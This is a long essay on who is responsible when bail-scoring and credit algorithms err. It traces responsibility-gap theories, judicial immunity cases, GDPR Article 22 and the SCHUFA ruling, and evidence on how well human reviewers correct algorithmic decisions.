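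Two invented mistakes show how the theories of responsibility for machines differ. In a state that by law jails everyone with a new-arrest score of 6, a man scores 6 instead of 5 because his record includes a missed court date, for which the court had sent the notice to an old address. He spends three weeks in jail and loses his job. In the second case, a lender refuses a loan to the woman who wants to replace her car because her credit report includes a late payment by a stranger with a similar name. Without that error, the lender would have approved her.

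### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can properly be held responsible. He set determinism aside as irrelevant to the practical problem.

1. People are responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
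2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible when it works as described and the manufacturer when it does not.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Neither therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
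5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. So there will be harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

A candle illustrates the second step. If it burns down the house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Such errors are part of how the system learns, so the manufacturer cannot remove them in advance.

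Neither invented mistake fits this argument well. The bail score comes from a fixed table and did what its designers said it would. The lender's model learned from past loans, but it stopped changing before the woman applied, and it treated a late payment as expected. Matthias's gap would arise if the model kept retraining itself on each week's repayments and began rejecting applicants with a certain kind of surname, for reasons nobody at the lender could have foreseen.

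Even then, the third step proves less than Matthias needs. He considers the reply that manufacturers can predict errors statistically, but rejects it because a statistic does not guarantee that errors won't occur. But a decision-maker can be responsible for running a risk without knowing which person a policy will harm. Suppose 40% of those who score 6 would be arrested again if released. A legislature that jails 1,000 of them chooses to jail about 600 people who it knows would not have been arrested again, even though it cannot identify them. Most harm from wrong predictions in bail and lending is of this kind, because whoever set the threshold knew how much harm to expect and accepted it. Matthias's argument applies better to harms that nobody had reason to look for.

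### Danaher's retribution gap

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates compensating victims from punishing wrongdoers, and thinks only punishment creates a lasting problem. A legislature can make a company pay for any harm its machine causes, without proof of carelessness, or set up an insurance fund, but neither remedy provides a person who deserves punishment.

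According to Danaher, people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer. He cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley in which people set punishments by how blameworthy the offender was, rather than by what would deter others. As robots cause more of the harm, he argues, people will try to blame the robots or their manufacturers and programmers. But robots lack the moral capacities needed to deserve punishment, and the manufacturers and programmers usually did not intend the harm and were not reckless or grossly negligent. People will therefore want to punish someone but have no proper target.

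The gap is easiest to see when an algorithm makes the opposite mistake and releases a man who then kills someone. If a magistrate had released him, the victim's family and the newspapers would know whom to accuse, fairly or not. After an automatic release, they would have only the state's statute and a table of points to blame. The man wrongly jailed for three weeks may also want someone punished, and money from a compensation fund may not satisfy him, but the woman probably wants her car loan more than she wants anyone punished.

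Danaher expects the gap to tempt people to find scapegoats and to weaken confidence in the rule of law, though it may also help those who want courts to put less weight on retribution. The gap is a mismatch between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, and he does not object to robots because of it. The mismatch is not an injustice in itself, because if nobody deserves punishment for the man's three weeks in jail, he is not wronged when nobody is punished.

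Danaher also limits his argument to machines that can do a great deal without human control. He borrows a scale of autonomy on which a landmine ranks very low, because it does one thing in response to pressure, and a self-driving car ranks much higher. A statute that jails everyone who scores 6 is much more like the landmine, and people have no difficulty blaming whoever lays a landmine.

### Four gaps instead of one

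Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "the responsibility gap" is at least four problems with different causes, and that some of them arise without any machine learning. Their definitions apply to the two invented mistakes like this:

| Gap | The jailed man | The refused woman |
|---|---|---|
| *Culpability*: a wrong occurs, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse | The clerk, the designers and the legislators each followed normal practice | The credit bureau, the software company and the managers did too |
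| *Moral accountability*: people cannot explain to one another what they are doing and why | The jailer knows only that the man scored 6 | The credit officer sees "9%" and cannot say where it came from |
| *Public accountability*: citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies | Officials refer him to a contractor, which keeps its methods secret | This arises only if a regulator cannot explain why it permits the model |
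| *Active responsibility*: people do not recognise or carry out their duty to prevent harm | Nobody thinks it is their job to check addresses before recording a missed date | Engineers watch the default rate, and nobody counts good applicants refused |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace part of the public gap to a change in who exercises discretion. Caseworkers who met claimants face to face used to have some freedom in applying the rules. When an agency automates the decision, that freedom passes to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who choose the data. The public rarely sees their work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of American states whose private contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems that allocated welfare benefits.

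The table also suggests that much of the problem has nothing to do with computers. Bureaucracies have long caused harm to which many people each contributed a little, which political theorists call the *problem of many hands*. A human magistrate who relied on the same wrong address would have left the man in much the same position. Active responsibility may be the most useful of the four categories, because someone can close that gap before anyone is hurt. For example, the court could make one official responsible for checking that notices arrive.

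### Replies that deny the gap

Several philosophers think that the responsibility gap either does not exist or does not matter. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that, if they do, it is not necessarily a problem.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller focus on whether a responsibility gap matters. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report, they compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse although nobody was at fault. We accept this if the builders took every reasonable precaution, kept the overall risk as low as the technology allows and did not expose anyone to an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI. This objection is weaker for bail scores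 and credit models, because decades of practice have shown what care involves: checking the records, testing the error rates and giving people a way to correct mistakes. In both invented cases somebody skipped one of these steps or a similar one, so the harm looks more like ordinary negligence than a responsibility gap.

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises his proposal as corrective, forward-looking responsibility. On this view, developers, lenders and courts can take responsibility for a harm by repairing it and changing the system, even if nobody deserved blame when it happened. The lender would delete the stranger's late payment, reconsider the woman's application and search for other customers with mixed-up files. The state would release the man, compensate him and correct the way it records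 missed dates. These steps would give both of them most of what they need, but would not close Danaher's gap.

Kiener goes further and argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He imagines a self-driving car whose software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone. The software engineer and the owner are both answerable, and neither can escape by pointing to the other. Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is a pie whose slices shrink as more people share it. A small contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer but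 does not remove it.

By this test, the man in jail can demand answers from the clerk who recorded the old address, the officials who run the scoring system and the legislators who chose 6 as the threshold. The woman's position is less clear. The credit bureau surely had an obligation to keep her file separate from a stranger's. The lender may owe applicants little beyond honesty and its legal duties, in which case it had no obligation to guard against refusing good customers. If we think she deserves an answer from the lender too, the law may have to create that obligation.

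When many people are responsible for a decision, each can truthfully point to the part the others played. A prisoner with six people to write to may therefore be no better off than one with nobody to write to. Kiener accepts that the real difficulty is dealing with so much responsibility in practice. The usual solution is to make one institution, such as the lender or the court, answer first and let it pursue the others.

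Tibebu and Shemtaga argue mathematically that appointing someone to be responsible will sometimes fail. They model groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and set four conditions for any scheme that assigns responsibility to individuals. Nobody may be responsible for something they did not help to cause, or beyond what they could foresee. For every type of outcome, at least one agent must have a substantial share, and the shares must add up to the whole. They prove that, in their model, schemes meeting all four conditions exist below a certain threshold of AI autonomy, but none exists above it if the group contains a loop in which people and AI agents react to one another.

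The proof does not affect Kiener's view, since it relies on the pie model of responsibility, which he rejects. It also hardly applies to a score that someone calculates once from a fixed table. It might apply to a courthouse where a judge, a clerk and several AI agents revised each other's drafts until nobody could tell who had introduced a mistake. Even there, a legislature could drop the last condition and accept that nobody bears some of the responsibility, or it could hold the court responsible for the result regardless of what the court could foresee.

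### The moral crumple zone

Institutions that want to blame a single person can usually find one. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame despite having had little control over what happened. She calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator's blame can protect the technology and the company behind it.

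One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had misjudged the state of the reactor. But a valve had stuck open, and a light in the control room had led them to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

A magistrate who has ninety files to clear in a morning and signs whatever the decision grid recommends is in a similar position. If one of those orders jails the wrong man, the county can truthfully say that a magistrate made the decision. The magistrate is partly to blame for choosing to sign unread orders, but the county set the workload, adopted the grid and benefited from the speed. Blaming only the magistrate would hide the county's part and leave the next magistrate with the same workload. The credit officer who takes the woman's call can play the same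 role at a bank.

However, not everyone blamed for a machine's mistake is in a crumple zone. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, told a senator that a law student was to blame for the errors in a docket entry. Neals has banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting, and said the student's law school also prohibits it in internships. A student who knowingly breaks a rule has control over that choice, but this student could not issue anything in the court's name. The errors became the court's because whoever approved the entry failed to catch them, and a judge's job includes answering for that failure.

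The Association of European Administrative Judges wants judges to be free of liability for faults in officially supplied tools. It is in effect asking governments not to make judges take the blame for failures they have little control over. That is a fair request if someone else agrees to answer for the tools. Whether a person who checks an algorithm's output has enough control to deserve blame depends on how the court or bank organises the checking.

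### Judges and lawsuits

People in the United States usually cannot hold judges liable for their rulings, so liability is a weak ground for defending human judges over algorithms. On 12 August 2026 the federal district judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which a litigant had sued a Nevada family court judge, Mari Parlade, for allegedly leaving a ruling entirely to AI.

According to Yona, in *No Can Sue*, Parlade denied five of T. Matthew Phillips's motions together as frivolous because they lacked the heading "memorandum of points and authorities", which the local rules require. Phillips said that he had included the words, but not in capital letters. He inferred that software had missed them and that Parlade had never looked at the motions. He argued that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act, so judicial immunity did not cover it.

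Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026), a post by Eugene Volokh, reproduces the main part of Navarro's opinion. Judges have absolute immunity from civil liability, even for rulings that are mistaken, malicious or beyond their authority, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction or the act was not judicial. The court decides whether an act was judicial by considering whether it is a normal function of a judge, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute arose from a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Navarro dismissed the suit permanently, writing that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that the dispute concerned Phillips's own case.

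Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI. Berman (2026) writes in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* that no fact in the opinion supports the accusation. Tired people also overlook headings. The decision also deserves limited weight as a precedent. Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, cited no authority for his claim that Parlade lacked jurisdiction. According to the US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), this was at least his tenth federal case alleging misconduct connected with the state courts. He had won none of them. A better-prepared litigant with evidence might get a more searching opinion, but probably not a different result, because the test for immunity depends on the kind of act, not on how the judge reached the decision.

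Immunity has limits, however. Later the same month, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against Kenneth King, a Michigan judge, over his treatment of a 15-year-old who fell asleep while he was talking to her class on a field trip. Reason's *Michigan judge can be sued for livestreaming a mock hearing of teen* (2026) reports that King had her detained and dressed in an orange jumpsuit, then put her through a livestreamed mock hearing. She was not a party to any case, so the court held that he was acting well outside his official role. The earlier ruling still protects a judge from liability for allegedly leaving the decision in a real case to a machine.

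The purpose of judicial immunity explains this contrast, which can seem perverse. If losing parties could sue judges, judges would have reason to favour the litigants most likely to sue. The law therefore directs losing parties to appeal instead. As a result, the man wrongly jailed for three weeks could not have won damages from a magistrate, however careless the magistrate had been.

Replacing the magistrate with an algorithm would not necessarily give a wrongly detained defendant anyone better to sue. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment after a man whom a New Jersey court had released before trial allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the assessment was not a "product" under the state's product liability law. A legislature could write a different law and make the supplier or the county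 pay for every wrongful detention. If compensation were all that mattered, an algorithm backed by a good insurance fund would then be better than a judge who is immune from suit.

### What a judge can answer for

The case for human judges has to rest on their being answerable for their rulings. Volokh points out that a litigant who thinks a state judge left a ruling to AI can still raise it on appeal, ask a higher court to order the judge to act, or complain to the disciplinary authorities. Those authorities moved King from handling the early stages of serious criminal cases to traffic court. None of these measures requires the judge to be liable for damages.

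An institution that uses an algorithm can also answer, by justifying its policy and admitting its errors. If the man asks the state why he was in jail, an honest official could reply, "We jail everyone who scores 6, we knew that many of them would have caused no trouble, and your score was wrong because of our mistake about your address." That is a real answer, and a more candid one than most defendants get from a magistrate. But the official cannot tell him why anyone thought that he in particular should be in jail, because nobody considered him individually.

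This kind of answer may be enough for the woman. The lender never claimed to have considered her as an individual, and she mostly needs it to correct the file and rerun her application. The man has a stronger claim to the other kind of answer, because the state used force against him and he could not go elsewhere. Engin and colleagues' demand that a person be responsible for each coercive decision is most persuasive in his case, though someone who thinks a fixed rule is a fair basis for detention will reply that the state owes him only a good rule and a correct record.

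A human decision gives the man more than an algorithm's only if the magistrate has considered his case. If Parlade had done what Phillips alleged, a higher court could still have asked her to justify the ruling, but she could only have described what the software produced or made up reasons afterwards. A magistrate who signed the man's order without reading it would be no better able to justify it.

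## Human review of algorithmic decisions

Courts and lenders that want an algorithm's speed often keep a person who can intervene. In court this person usually reviews the case before the decision, while at a lender the review usually happens afterwards and only on request. Lawmakers like this compromise because it seems to spare them a choice between machines and people. But a magistrate who signs orders without reading them still formally counts as a safeguard, so the protection that review offers depends largely on what the reviewer can see and do.

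### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the woman who was refused a car loan calls the lender, and a credit officer opens her file. If the screen shows only "9%, decline", the officer can do no more than repeat the refusal. To reconsider it, the officer needs the facts behind the estimate, including the late payment that may belong to a stranger, and preferably something the software never had, such as her eleven years in her previous job. A reviewer who has the same data as the algorithm can improve on its decision only by weighing the data better, and the research on formulas suggests that people seldom do.

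The reviewer also needs *time*. A magistrate with ninety files and a three-hour morning has two minutes for each, which is enough to notice a missing page but not to find out where the court sent a letter. The reviewer needs *competence*, which includes knowing what a score means. A magistrate who takes a 5 on a six-point scale to mean five chances in six of a new arrest will overreact to it. The reviewer also needs the *power* to change the result, and has little of it if the employer counts every reversal against them.

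A human reviewer can make an algorithm's decisions worse. Suppose an algorithm gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A reviewer who reverses ten decisions at random will correct about two mistakes and create about eight. Reversals improve the results only if more than half of the reversed decisions were wrong, so the reviewer has to be much better than chance at finding the mistakes.

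The required share changes if the mistakes are not equally bad. The car lender in the threshold calculation broke even at a 10% risk of default, so it profits from a reviewer's reversals only if more than 90% of the applicants approved through them repay. Counting the $700 that going without a car costs a good applicant lowers the required share to about 79%. A lender that judges its reviewers only by its own profits will therefore want them to reverse fewer refusals than would be best for everyone concerned.

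### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known right to human review is in Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

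The right has three exceptions. An institution may automate the decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the institution relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So a European lender that can rely on the contract exception may let software refuse the woman, as long as a person reviews her case if she asks.

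A company could try to get around the word "solely" in Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve" on everything the software proposes. The EU's data protection regulators ruled this out in guidance they endorsed in 2018, which requires human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, whose staff had played a largely symbolic part in cutting some drivers off from the app. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine for Uber.

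In December 2023, the European Court of Justice dealt with a subtler way around the article in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to meet their payments and sells them to banks. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision, not SCHUFA.

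The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make the contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The European court reasoned that people would lose their protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank could point to the employee who signed the letter, and could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an institution has to comply even if nobody complains.

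The ruling makes it harder to disguise an automated decision by having a clerk sign off on it. Oddly, though, whether SCHUFA has made a decision now depends on how a bank uses the score, which SCHUFA does not control and may not know. If the bank also considers the rest of the application, the same score can count as only advice. SCHUFA can correct a score but cannot grant a loan, so an applicant who gets human intervention from SCHUFA may still have to persuade the bank.

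### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the article as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. Instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with three exceptions, the article would list those exceptions as the cases in which institutions may make such decisions. A lender could also rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". That would defeat the argument that a lender never needs to automate a refusal because it could always hire a credit officer.

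European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected in *Beyond Simplification* that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as credit and employment, and that human intervention could become a formality. The first warning is plausible, though lenders already automate credit decisions. The second is more speculative, because the Commission proposed to replace only the first two paragraphs of the article, and the right to human intervention is in the third.

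The national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a February draft that appeared to drop the change to Article 22, but part of the change later returned. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026), who had wanted the Commission's reforms to go through, reports that a draft of 21 May kept the "right not to be subject" and moved the point about contracts into a recital, a non-binding passage that guides interpretation. A June draft by the Council of the EU (2026) also has this recital, which says that a company may automate a decision even if a human could take it. The Council of the EU's (2026) draft negotiating mandate from that month also kept the right to obtain human intervention.

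The governments were not ready to adopt that mandate. Tar (2026) reported in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* that it was taken off the agenda of a late-June meeting of ambassadors. The Council of the EU announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations over the final law cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026) expects in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Article 22 applies unchanged until a text agreed by both institutions takes effect.

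### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Borrowers in the EU gained a more specific right on 20 November 2026, when the new Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 that are not secured on a home. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request human intervention, which consists of a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to express a point of view, and a review of the assessment and the loan decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer about these rights.

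The word "involves" makes this right wider than the one in Article 22. A lender cannot avoid it by showing that an employee took part in the original decision. It also lets someone like the woman in the car loan example tell the reviewer about her eleven years in one job and ask for a new decision, which an explanation alone would not let her do. She still has no right to the loan, and the directive does not specify how long the reviewer must spend or how much weight to give her history. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so much will depend on national regulators. It is too early to know how often reviewers change decisions.

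The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The makers of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and disregard or reverse its output. The court or lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

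These requirements nearly match the list of what a reviewer needs, but the Act lets the institution decide how much time a reviewer gets. They are not yet in force. Barczentewicz reports a provisional agreement in May 2026 to postpone the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027, and the amendment became law in July. Even once they apply, they will bind institutions, and the Act will not give a defendant or borrower a right to have a person reconsider the case.

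When European police and criminal courts process data to prosecute or punish offenders, a separate 2016 directive applies instead of Article 22. It requires member states to forbid adverse decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. A European statute that jailed everyone with a certain score would have to provide that right and also meet the human rights convention's requirement for a judge.

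### Loomis and American law

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. A refused borrower is entitled to reasons and can dispute mistakes in a credit report, but no federal statute gives every applicant a right to have a person reconsider the application. Limits on risk scores in criminal cases come mainly from the constitutional guarantee of due process. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016.

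Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to using a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS algorithm rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he was entitled to an individualized sentence, and that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret.

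The court replied that he could at least check the facts that went into the score, since they came from public records and his own answers. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, but they may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also give other reasons that are enough by themselves to support the sentence. Any report containing a score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies suggest the tool overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

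These conditions are weaker than they look. A judge who has seen the words "high risk" cannot easily work out what sentence would have seemed right without them. The trial judge in *Loomis* said the sentence would have been the same without the score, but nobody could test that. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how far judges should discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, added that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a problem in the case. A trial judge reading a bar chart before sentencing is likely to find the tool harder to understand than seven justices who had full written arguments.

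The Wisconsin and European courts started from different points but arrived at similar tests. Both looked at how much weight the human decision-maker gave the score, and neither treated a human's presence as enough. Researchers can estimate that weight across thousands of cases, though it is difficult to observe in a single one.

### What judges do with risk scores

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the tools that Virginia introduced for sentencing in the early 2000s. The legislature had hoped to divert a quarter of prison-bound nonviolent offenders. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the tools were introduced, and sentences for offenders whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. Judges responded to the scores by giving shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer sentences to people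 with high ones. But total imprisonment did not clearly fall, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is that the judges treated youth differently from the way the tool scored it. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raised the score. The judges continued to treat it as a reason for leniency, as judges traditionally have, because they consider young offenders less to blame. This leniency is better described as a disagreement about what a sentence is for, although a researcher who counted only reoffending would record it as a mistake. A reviewer who overrides a score for such a reason may be exercising the very judgement that the law was meant to preserve.

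Bail gives judges less room for that defence, because the law usually allows them to consider little besides risk. The study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang is therefore a fairer test of skill. They used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to compare the misconduct that resulted from each judge's overrides with what would have resulted if the algorithm had released the same share of people. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random.

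The other tenth of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and her colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events. This suggests that a court could gain more by identifying which judges are good at overriding the algorithm than by giving them all the same freedom. But that would be awkward, because a chief judge would have to tell most colleagues that their overrides do harm, and defendants still could not choose their judge.

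The randomised trial in Dane County also tested whether seeing the Public Safety Assessment changed the judge's decisions. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that it made little overall difference to those decisions or to defendants' later behaviour. They found only suggestive evidence that it may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the assessment rated as risky. The later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

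This result is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that judges will obey a machine. In the cases the judge decided without seeing the assessment, the judge's decision differed from it about 30% of the time, so seeing it could have changed many decisions. The same result is discouraging for a county that bought the tool to improve its decisions. The evidence also comes from only one place, where the judge had few reasons to defer to the assessment.

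Incentives can make judges defer more to algorithmic recommendations. Alex Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where the authorities recommended release without money bail for some defendants but not for others who were otherwise similar. Judges were noticeably more lenient when they had the recommendation. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on official advice will attract less criticism if that person commits a crime. Her earlier work on Kentucky found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. Human review can therefore lead to unequal treatment even when the algorithm treats similar defendants alike.

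### What reviewers do at lenders and public agencies

Lenders' employees change algorithms' results when their work allows it. At the American bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied, managers altered more than a third of the scorecard's ratings in the group for which detailed figures are available. At the Polish job centres that used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into categories, clerks changed the category in 0.58% of cases. The clerks may have made so few changes because the category was nearly always right, but critics of the system also reported that clerks had little time for each person and feared trouble with their supervisors.

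A second review can help lenders. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015), Tobias Berg analysed about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank, where riskier applications needed approval from a separate risk department. He compared applications just above and just below the cut-off for this extra check and estimated that the check reduced defaults by more than half. Trade credit suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment also did better when they could adjust a score.

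These reviewers had information beyond the score, and their employers wanted them to use it. They were also protecting the lender. The risk department in Berg's bank looked for bad loans among applications that a loan officer wanted to approve. A person who reviews refusals at an applicant's request is looking for good loans that the lender has missed. The lender can tell much less about how well that person does the job, because it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berg's result shows that reviewers can be skilled, but it gives little reason to expect that lenders will use that skill to help people they have turned down.

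Human review has been a poor protection against discrimination. In an experiment published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025 as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made simulated lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow it as those advised by one designed to be fair, so having a person in charge did not stop the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the advice.

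Human reviewers can miss discrimination because it is a pattern across many applications, and they see one at a time. If a model adds two percentage points to the estimated risk of everyone from a certain district, each estimate may look reasonable, and only someone who compares hundreds of them will notice. An auditor with the full records can do this much more easily than a credit officer with one file.

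A risk score can also change how much weight its users give to risk. In an experiment published in 2021, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make decisions about pretrial release or government home-improvement loans, with or without a risk score. The score made their predictions more accurate. But in the bail cases it also made them react more strongly to risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases it made them more cautious, and they gave out 8.3% less aid. The participants were not officials, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a court or an agency. The change in how people weighed risk is still a concern for anyone who wants algorithms only to predict risk and people to decide how much it matters.

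### Green's objection

Green turned such findings into a general criticism of human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world that prescribe some form of human review. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

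1. These policies permit governments to use algorithms that would be unacceptable by themselves, on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects people only if the overseers can recognise an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
3. The evidence suggests that people are generally unable to do this reliably.
4. So the policies justify the use of flawed algorithms without correcting the flaws.

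Green adds that the policies let an agency that adopted a bad tool, and the company that sold it, shift blame to the official who failed to catch the error. The official becomes a "moral crumple zone". The *Loomis* ruling fits this description quite well. The court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but let judges keep using it, relying on them to account for doubts it could not resolve.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warned of "human-washing". Their experiments suggest that a government can win public acceptance of algorithmic decisions by adding a person who does very little, which further supports Green's argument.

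Step 3 is the most open to challenge. Much of the evidence concerns people who checked forecasts using the same facts as the algorithm, a task they could be expected to do poorly. The tenth of bail judges who beat the algorithm, and Berg's risk managers, show that some reviewers can review forecasts well. Green's proposal allows for this. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would be able to examine and approve that case before the agency adopted the tool. A county could still have magistrates review risk scores, but it would first have to test whether its own magistrates improve the results.

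### Bad data and unusual cases

Defenders of review can also reply that it can be useful without correcting a model's general flaws. It can catch problems in individual cases, such as a wrong address, a stranger's late payment on the applicant's record, or circumstances that nobody foresaw. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found good evidence for this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Call workers at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the system miscalculated some scores. The workers did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

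The workers had listened to the call and could look up the family's records, so they had their own reasons to think a score looked odd. A magistrate who has only the score and the nine facts behind it would have missed the same fault. Appeals have another advantage, because the person affected knows things about the case that no employee would think to check. The man in Houston knows where he was living when the court wrote to him, and Catherine Taylor lost the housing assistance because of a record that she knew was not hers.

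This reply is strong, but it supports less than most policies promise. Correcting a wrong address on appeal does not fix a threshold that is too strict or a model that overestimates the risk of a whole district. Appeals also help only the people who make them. Suppose a lender's faulty data lead it to refuse 1,000 good applicants, 100 of them ask for a review, and reviewers correct 60 of those refusals. Although the reviewers did well with the cases they saw, 940 people still have no loan. The lender could reach many of them by tracing each corrected error to its source and searching for everyone else it affected, but neither Article 22 nor the right to review in the Consumer Credit Directive expressly requires this.

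Institutions can test whether their reviewers are paying attention. A lender or court could include some files with a known error, such as a late payment recorded under a different date of birth, and count how many the reviewers catch. It could also publish how often reviewers change a decision and why. A reversal rate near zero is a warning sign, but it does not prove carelessness, because reviewers would have little to change if the algorithm were excellent and its data clean. The planted errors help distinguish careless reviewers from a good algorithm, because an attentive reviewer will catch them however good the algorithm is.

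The timing of a review matters as much as its quality. A woman refused credit because of an error in her file can wait a few days for a credit officer to correct it, and if the review succeeds she will get nearly everything the first decision denied her. If a state lets a score decide a man's detention and a judge hears his appeal three weeks later, the judge may spot an error such as a wrong address at once and still be unable to undo most of the harm, because the man cannot get back the time he spent in a cell. A right to review detention is worth much more if a judge considers the case before the order takes effect, or within hours of it.
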